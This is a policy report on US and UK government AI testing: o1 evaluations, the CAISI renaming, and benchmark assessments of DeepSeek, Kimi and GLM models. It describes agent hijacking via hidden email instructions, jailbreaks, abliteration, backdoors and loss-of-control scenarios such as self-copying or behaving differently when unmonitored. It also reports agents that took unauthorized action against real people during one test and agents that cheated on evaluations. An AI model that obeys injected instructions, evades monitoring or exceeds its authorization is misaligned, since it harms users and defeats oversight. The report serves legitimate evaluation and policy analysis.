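| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Only o1's 45% on Cybench stood out. The model solved every challenge that any of the others solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. The margins of error overlap, but this pattern is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference than the percentages alone. It solved one of the three cryptography challenges in all ten attempts, but another in only three and the last in only one. Like the other models, o1 solved nothing that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

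On UK AISI's hacking tasks, o1 performed slightly worse than Sonnet, though the differences were mostly within the margin of error. If only one institute had tested o1, the public would have been told either that it was the best model at hacking so far or that it was slightly worse than a model already on sale. Together, the two institutes' different tasks showed that how o1 compared with other models depended on the kind of hacking.

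In biology, o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models. To check the exam itself, US AISI also rewrote five groups of sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that models had been getting some multiple-choice questions right by elimination. But many of the wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 when the correct answer was 379. Such answers might still be useful to a scientist, so the stricter format may have slightly understated the model's ability.

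The low scores need more caution than the high ones, because the version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff wrote workarounds and ran the full test again. NIST warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the evaluations, and made no claim about any other version. UK AISI went further on hacking and wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities in the time available. This is a serious gap in a safety test, because a patient attacker would eventually reach that limit.

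The o1 report also shows signs of haste. Its summary gives the model's score on apprentice-level hacking tasks as 46%, but its results section gives 36%, the figure NIST used. There were 13 tasks, and no whole number of solved tasks would produce 36%, so that figure may be an estimate or an error. On the American machine-learning problems, Sonnet averaged 57% in November. In December, after US AISI changed the limits on time and steps, none of the comparison models, including Sonnet, scored above 49%.

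The tests still have value. The institutes published their methods in enough detail for outsiders to find these problems, and most companies gave less detail about their own tests. But the scores can't justify a rule such as "do not release a model that scores above 40%", because a change in the testing software could move a model's score across that threshold.

### The work on safeguards in 2025

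The two institutes published no further joint report of this kind on a new OpenAI or Anthropic model in the first nine months of 2025. Their next joint announcement about the two companies came on September 25, 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that the US institute, by then renamed CAISI, had worked with both companies to find security problems in their systems, in partnership with UK AISI. NIST did not list the problems but referred readers to the companies' posts about the improvements they had made.

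In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI wrote that the center had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. UK AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI made changes in response.

Anthropic's post, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, describes a longer process in which the company gave both institutes access to successive versions of the filters that protect its models. The institutes found several ways around the filters, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses. In one case it redesigned part of the system instead of blocking a single attack.

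This approach has two advantages over the 2024 evaluations. The testers could check whether a repair held, and a confirmed weakness is easier to act on than a score with a margin of 13 points.

The public, however, learned less from the 2025 tests than from the 2024 reports, which included task lists, scores and mistakes. In 2025 nearly everything outsiders knew about how severe the weaknesses were and how quickly they were fixed came from the companies that had made the products. There was good reason to keep the methods secret, at least until the weaknesses were fixed, but nobody published how many attacks the testers had tried or whether any weaknesses remained.

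### Who tests first

The partnership continued under the Trump administration. In 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and UK AISI published the preliminary findings. In September, though, the White House moved to put the British testers second in line for new American models.

Politico reported on September 24 that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior administration official told Politico that "this has been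 our policy with every new frontier model".

If so, the policy was fairly new, since the two institutes had tested Sonnet and o1 during the same period before release. Circumstances had since changed, with the White House weighing the cybersecurity risks of more capable models after a series of incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan adds that earlier in 2026 the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

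Anthropic appeared to go along with the request. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to some American organizations. The company wrote that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible. The journalist Ross Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that his staff had not had access to Mythos 5.1.

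Whether OpenAI also held a model back is unclear. Both companies declined to comment, Anthropic to Politico and OpenAI to Bloomberg.

There is a reasonable case for testing models in the United States first. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the government has an interest in fixing its own systems before more people have access to the model. Giving more organizations early access also increases the risk of a leak. However, Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States, and its institute had handled unreleased American models for about two years.

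The request that UK AISI wait its turn was also more restrictive than it sounds, because the period between a finished model and its launch is short. A tester who has to wait for another government may get the model only a few days before release, or afterward. The 2024 evaluations give some idea of what would be lost. US AISI had relied mainly on public questions and publicly known attacks. The British side supplied the private hacking tasks, the experts who coached the model through its failures and the privately developed jailbreaks. The center may have built more of its own tests since then, but UK AISI was still, in Bloomberg's description, the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

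On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed this. The original restriction was a request with no published rule behind it, so there was no public document to withdraw.

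UK AISI kept publishing in 2026. It could test models already on the market, so its output did not depend entirely on early access. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute also disclosed a failure in one of its own routine hacking evaluations, during which AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm, a risk that American testers share.

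## What changed when the institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025?

US AISI published its o1 results a month before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Over the next six months, the executive order behind its work was revoked, its director left, and the office was renamed. The Commerce Department announced the new name, CAISI, on June 3, 2025. It kept the office and most of its testing program, but narrowed the range of risks the office was to look for and added tasks that had more to do with competition against China than with the safety of American models.

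### January to June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20. Three days later he signed a replacement, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. The replacement did not mention the institute.

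Elizabeth Kelly announced her departure in early February, after a year as director. She later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models her staff had tested. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to the AI Action Summit in Paris the same month. The delegation included no one from the institute, although the summit was a successor to the one at Bletchley Park, where the United States had committed the institute to a partnership with its British counterpart. Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain renamed its own institute that week, replacing "safety" with "security", months before the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name.

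The institute's staff were also at risk. In February, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees as part of cuts driven by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires and have little protection against dismissal. The institute had been hiring for only a year, so few of its staff were past probation. It narrowly avoided major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*.

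In March 2025, three months before the renaming, Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's consortium a revised research agreement. The new version dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias" in models.

On May 29, Axios reported that the administration planned to call the office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. According to one person who had seen an early draft of the press release, the office would keep largely the same responsibilities, including international work. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the S in the initials now stood for "standards" instead of "safety". It is unclear who took "safety" out of the draft name, or why. Lutnick could rename the institute without Congress because no statute had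 created it.

### The old and new mandates

US AISI never had a single charter, so its mandate was spread across several documents. A White House fact sheet from November 2023 described its planned jobs. The institute's May 2024 strategy set three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices, and supporting the institutions and communities working on it. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI gave the most specific instructions about testing. The main text for CAISI is the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which lists six tasks.

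| Subject | US AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | Government's primary contact for voluntary testing | Industry's primary contact for testing and joint research |
| Terms of testing | Voluntary and unclassified, before and after release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations; timing not mentioned |
| Risks to test for | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy; civil rights where appropriate | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
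| Guidance | Safety, security and trustworthiness, for developers and regulators | Security of AI systems; voluntary standards for industry |
| Adversaries' models | No separate task | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors, foreign influence |
| Other governments | Shared research with similar institutes | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"; US dominance of standards |

Much of the testing mandate stayed the same, and some of its language dates back to Biden. In his memorandum, Biden had already made the institute the government's primary point of contact with AI developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified testing. Lutnick kept that arrangement, as well as the cooperation with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies that US AISI had organized through the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024.

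Lutnick's statement does not mention testing models before their release, which had been the main purpose of the 2024 agreements. But the center continued to do such tests, and its May 2026 agreements explicitly provide for them.

Two of the six tasks concern the AI systems of adversaries, which in practice has mostly meant China. For one of them, the center compares American and foreign systems, tracks who is adopting the foreign ones, and assesses international competition. This is closer to market intelligence than to safety testing. Officials deciding on export controls would want to know if a Chinese model was six months behind the best American one, but they could not learn from that whether either model is dangerous.

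The other task is to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger activates. For example, a coding model might write sound programs for everyone except users at one company, whose programs would contain a flaw that an attacker knew about. Backdoors are a sensible worry but very hard to rule out, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. The center has since evaluated several Chinese models.

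The international role changed the most. In November 2024, US AISI hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar government bodies, which aimed to develop common testing methods. CAISI's job is to represent American interests abroad, guard against foreign regulation of American technology, and ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". NIST has long worked on international standards, but arguing against other countries' laws is an odd job for an office of test scientists. If CAISI finds an American model safe, a European official might reasonably wonder whether its duty to promote American interests influenced the finding. CAISI still cooperated with Britain on technical work, including the safeguard tests of 2025.

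The department also dropped the 2023 fact sheet's promise of technical guidance for regulators considering rules on subjects such as watermarking, algorithmic discrimination and privacy. This was the closest the institute came to a role in regulation, and CAISI's tasks include nothing like it. Biden's order opens with harms that include fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and the displacement of workers. The 2025 mandate mentions none of these, and Lutnick's statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

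Most of these cuts were to work the institute might have done later, rather than work it was already doing. The institute's two joint reports with UK AISI contain no tests for bias, fraud or disinformation, and Rob Reich described its work as a narrow range of tests on specific dangers. The main exception was AI-generated content, since labeling it was one of the consortium's subjects.

### What counts as a demonstrable risk

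Lutnick's statement does not define "demonstrable risks". It introduces its three examples with "such as", so the center could add others. In ordinary usage, a risk is demonstrable if someone can produce evidence of it. Hacking is the clearest case, because a tester can put a model on an isolated network and see whether it breaks in.

The other two examples, biosecurity and chemical weapons, are tested less directly. Evaluators won't let a model help a novice make a real nerve agent or pathogen to prove that it can, so they use exam questions, harmless substitutes or uplift studies. If biosecurity counts as a demonstrable risk, "demonstrable" can't mean that the center has to see the harm itself.

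The phrase is also part of a task about national security, which narrows it further. A hiring program that rejects qualified women does demonstrable harm, and so does a cloned voice that tricks a customer into emptying a bank account, but neither would usually count as a national security risk. Nuclear weapons would, but they are not among the examples, probably because Biden's memorandum had given the lead on nuclear risks to the Department of Energy.

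The most important doubtful case is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot easily stop them. A model might copy itself to another computer, hide its actions, or sabotage the training of its successor. This concern was common in the earlier documents. The companies' 2023 commitments included testing for self-copying, and the definition in Biden's order included models that could evade human control through deception.

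The October 2024 memorandum listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" as risks to test for. Lutnick's statement lists the first three in the same order but omits the fourth. The omission looks deliberate, although the drafter may have thought "such as" covered the rest.

How much this matters depends on the standard of proof. If the center may only test for dangers that have already appeared in a working model, its tests for loss of control will probably come too late. But the abilities that would make loss of control possible can be tested now. An evaluator can check whether a model can copy its weights to another machine, whether it behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored, and how well it does AI research on its own. Hacking tests work the same way, since they show that a model can find and use a software flaw without a real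 attack. If evidence of these abilities is enough, loss of control belongs on the list. The argument has become stronger since June 2025, because UK AISI has reported that agents in one of its evaluations took unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

A narrow list has some merit, because a small office can't test for everything and a hacking score is easier to defend to a skeptical company than a score for deceptiveness. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* makes a different complaint, that even with CAISI the government has too little capacity to deal with catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. If that is right, adding two words to the mandate would achieve little without more people and equipment.

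The statement's treatment of covert behavior is harder to defend. It directs the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems but gives no such instruction for American ones. A foreign government can plant deceptive behavior in a model, but training can also produce it by accident in any country, and similar tests would help with both. In practice, the center's staff have not avoided the subject. Their research blog, featured on the center's NIST page, includes a post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

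### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, the document Trump had ordered in January. It consists of recommended actions for federal agencies, so it neither binds companies nor provides money. It gave CAISI a part in quite a few of them:

- evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that know about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
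- looking for backdoors and other weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems, particularly where American infrastructure and businesses use them
- studying whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publishing the results where appropriate
- working with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems
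- helping to write guidelines for agencies that want to evaluate their own AI systems, and hosting meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods
- helping American developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal employees
- working with industry on standards for responding to AI incidents, and advising agencies when incidents happen
- recruiting leading AI researchers.

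The first two items mostly repeat Lutnick's statement, but the plan is broader in a few places. It covers risks that frontier models "may pose" in the near future, a looser standard than Lutnick's "demonstrable" risks. It also includes nuclear and radiological weapons again, with help from other agencies. The research program with DARPA, on interpretability and control, restores part of what the June statement left out. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, and control research looks for ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Both are standard responses to the danger of losing control of AI. The plan justifies the work mainly by the need for predictable systems in defense and other high-stakes uses, but the research would be useful whatever the reason for funding it.

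The task about Chinese talking points is different because grading a model's answers about Tiananmen Square tests its political content, not what it could do for an attacker. There is a reasonable argument for it, since many Americans use Chinese models and may not notice what is missing. But the administration was willing to have government scientists study political slant in models only if the slant was Chinese, because the same part of the plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

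### Continuity or a change of purpose

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had asked Congress to write the institute into law, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). FedScoop likewise reported that the center would keep evaluating AI's capabilities and vulnerabilities, as US AISI had.

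Carson's description fits about half the text. The tasks on guidelines, on voluntary agreements and testing, and on work with other agencies continue what US AISI did. The two tasks about adversaries' systems and the one about foreign regulation had little precedent at US AISI. Carson had a reason to stress continuity, because his group wanted the office to survive under a Republican administration. MacKenzie traces NIST's work on frontier AI back to Trump's first term, but NIST had no office for testing frontier models until 2023. Carson's description still fits the core mission, since the center kept testing the same companies' models for the same three kinds of risk.

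Paulo Carvao, who writes on AI policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued that language about governing AI "is never neutral" and that the new name marked a change in priorities from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all" (Carvao, 2025).

The text supports a good part of this. Guidance for regulators and system autonomy disappeared, and international competition became a subject of study in its own right. But "above all" goes too far. "Innovation" appears in the center's name and in Lutnick's remarks but in none of the six tasks, most of which are about finding security problems. If the administration had cared only about speed, it could have closed the office, and it did come fairly close to gutting it in February 2025. National security was the main replacement for the older idea of safety, and national security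 tests may be just as inconvenient for companies that want to move quickly.

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". This is wrong about US AISI, which could not regulate anyone. Its guidance was voluntary, and its published tests had nothing to do with what people were allowed to say. He may have been thinking of Biden's AI policy as a whole, which did include mandatory reporting for the largest models. Lutnick also promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", then said in the next sentence that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". In an earlier piece, Carvao called this language "somewhat contradictory".

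The stronger part of his case is that the department should use its scientific expertise to understand what these systems can do and find their weaknesses. Kelly made a similar argument in 2024, that the government has expertise the companies lack. A small office that can't compel anyone probably does best by offering developers something they can't get elsewhere. This is a respectable reason to concentrate on national security, but it would have applied equally before the renaming.

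### The second renaming

Trump wanted to rename the technology itself. On the day the Action Plan came out, he told an AI summit in Washington that he couldn't stand the word "artificial", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. He acted on this 14 months later, on September 29, 2026, by signing Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). He explained the choice by calling the technology "extreme intelligence" and "superior intelligence", as quoted in IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

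Under the order, federal agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, according to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm. By September 30, NIST's main page on AI had become a page on *Super intelligence*. The center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was in use by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The center was therefore almost certainly renamed in the two weeks after the order.

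The mandate hardly changed. NIST lists the same six tasks for CAISSI that Lutnick gave CAISI, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that the center now works on standards with "NIST staff", where the 2025 text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. That change could reflect a reorganization or just tidier wording, and it may predate the new name. The list still refers to "demonstrable" risks and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It also still refers to the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, so whoever updated the page seems to have replaced only the one term.

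The new term is likely to mislead people. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and much of the worry about losing control of AI concerns such systems. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate. The order's definition includes everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, meaning any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people set.

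That definition may not last. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new legal one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Wiley Rein expects any proposal to affect the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards. Only Congress can amend those laws, so for now they still use the term "artificial intelligence".

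## What has the center tested and published since it was renamed?

Since June 2025 the center has published six evaluations of Chinese AI models and none devoted to an American model. It has also written guidance on how to test AI and helped a private company build a chemistry benchmark. It tests American models under its agreements with developers but keeps most of the results private.

### DeepSeek in 2025

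The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that performed well, cost little to train and was free to download. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30. It was the first comprehensive comparison by a government agency of DeepSeek and American frontier models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

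CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

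The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In December 2025, NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, about a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company. The table gives scores from that evaluation on eight of the benchmarks, as a percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Better of GPT-5 and Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
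|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
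| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek's models were far behind at hacking and barely behind on general knowledge. The gpt-oss column matters because gpt-oss, like the DeepSeek models, is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights so that people can download and run the model themselves. DeepSeek V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", which was a fair description of the best closed models but a poor one of open-weight models.

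The cost result was more surprising, given DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. CAISI found that one American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level. This is the cost of using a model, not training it, and it depends on both the price per token (a short piece of text) and how many tokens the model uses to finish a task. A model with a low price per token can therefore still be expensive to use.

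CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads for its user, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In a separate test with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

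When CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI's staff, however, called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in their methods, and wrote that by including a model they were not claiming it was superior "on any specific task or in general", MeriTalk reported.

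### Was the comparison fair?

Eric Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake too, but several of his objections are worth taking seriously.

Hartford argued that CAISI had failed to distinguish clearly between two ways of using DeepSeek. The company's own app sends the user's prompts to servers in China, whereas a copy of the model on the user's own computer sends nothing. He is right about privacy and that CAISI reported no backdoor, but the hijacking result doesn't depend on where the model runs. An agent on an American company's own server can still read a malicious email and hand over an employee's password.

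Hartford also complained that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral, and older American models that might have been just as easy to jailbreak. The complaint about open models is only partly right, since CAISI did include gpt-oss. The center's own 2024 tests support the complaint about older models, because known jailbreaks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those tests used different requests and attacks, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but they found much the same weakness in a leading American model a year earlier. DeepSeek may simply have been behind on safeguards, as it was on hacking.

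His third objection, that outsiders can't reproduce the private benchmarks, is a fair one. Private questions keep developers from training a model to pass the test, but they require the public to trust the tester, and Lutnick's remarks did not help build that trust.

CAISI has come closest to replying in its later evaluations, where it explains more of its method and includes some results favorable to the Chinese models.

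### From Kimi K2 to DeepSeek V4

CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. When CAISI asked its political questions in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. Americans who use the model in Chinese would therefore get noticeably more censored answers than those who use it in English, a difference that a test in English alone would have missed.

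In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it about two months behind, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains how CAISI reached its estimate.

CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams. It treats each model as a student with an unknown ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with an unknown difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

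p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance rises toward 1 as ability increases above difficulty and falls toward 0 as it drops below. CAISI recorded which models had solved which tasks, then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record. It converted the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten.

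V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14 (10^(460/400)), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance. CAISI estimated the lag by finding when the best American models had been at V4's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability and that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. V4 did not fit these assumptions very well. It slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, but it solved 32% of the hacking challenges to Opus 4.6's 46%, and scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so those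 two benchmarks made up 40% of the result. V4's hacking score was also an estimate from part of the test. Eight months is a reasonable summary of the overall gap, but the gap in mathematics is quite different from the gap in hacking.

CAISI wrote that it had settled on its benchmarks before seeing the results, which partly answers the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. DeepSeek had also chosen which benchmarks to report, and its selection made its model look good.

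The cost comparison had the opposite result from the one in 2025. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that performed about as well on public benchmarks and wasn't much more expensive per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more. CAISI's decision to publish this suggests that it wasn't only trying to make Chinese AI look bad.

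### GLM-5.2 and its successors

The most extensive of the 2026 evaluations covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16. CAISI finished the evaluation on July 8 and published it on July 17, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In separate tests, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks.

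The table gives some of the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), rounded to whole percentages, and their margins of error in percentage points. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing attacks) | 21 | 57 | 38 | 41 | about 1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39 | 66 | 48 | 71 | about 3 |
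| PortBench (software) | 42 | 80 | 61 | 78 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91 | 93 | 91 | 96 | 1.5 to 2 |

ExploitBench tests a model on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, and scores it by how much control over the program its attack gains. The models are nearly tied on the science questions, so that benchmark no longer distinguishes them.

CAISI's security findings for GLM-5.2 were mixed, but better than the 2025 results for DeepSeek. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American models.

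GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack without any stated criminal purpose. An evaluator who used only the 30 requests would have thought the safeguards fairly good. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

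These results understate the risk of misuse, as CAISI acknowledged. CAISI tested only what an attacker could achieve by writing prompts, but anyone who has the weights can edit them to remove the refusals altogether, a technique called abliteration.

A week later the center and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, before the company's planned deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, although the network had no active defenders. The best American models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

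Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI published an assessment of its hacking abilities on September 17. CAISI again found the model to be the strongest open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Their figures are plausible given that GLM-5.2 had never refused to build an attack.

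The center's tasks include assessing international competition, so the GLM-5.2 assessment also covers Z.ai's stock market listing, 2025 revenue ($105 million) and roughly tenfold rise in market value.

### Research on testing

The center has also worked on how to test models well. NIST AI 800-2, a draft that was open for comment until March 31, 2026, proposes practices for automated benchmarks, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics, and NIST AI 800-4 covers monitoring models after release.

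NIST AI 800-3 centers on a distinction between two kinds of accuracy. ExecutiveGov describes benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as expected performance on a broader population of similar questions. The two can require different calculations, and an evaluator who confuses them may be far too confident.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model always gets the same 70 right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. Running the test again would give the same score, so there is no uncertainty about it.

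To estimate how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, the evaluator treats the 100 questions as a sample. A different sample might have been easier or harder, so the estimate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points.

Suppose the evaluator asks each of the 100 questions ten times and gets the same answer every time. The standard error for generalized accuracy is still 4.6 points, because the repeated answers give no information about new questions. Putting 1,000 into the formula instead of 100 would give about 1.4 points, which overstates the precision.

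Real AI models fall between these extremes, since they answer some questions differently each time. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate separately how much results vary between questions and between attempts. These can measure uncertainty more precisely if the evaluator specifies the statistical model correctly.

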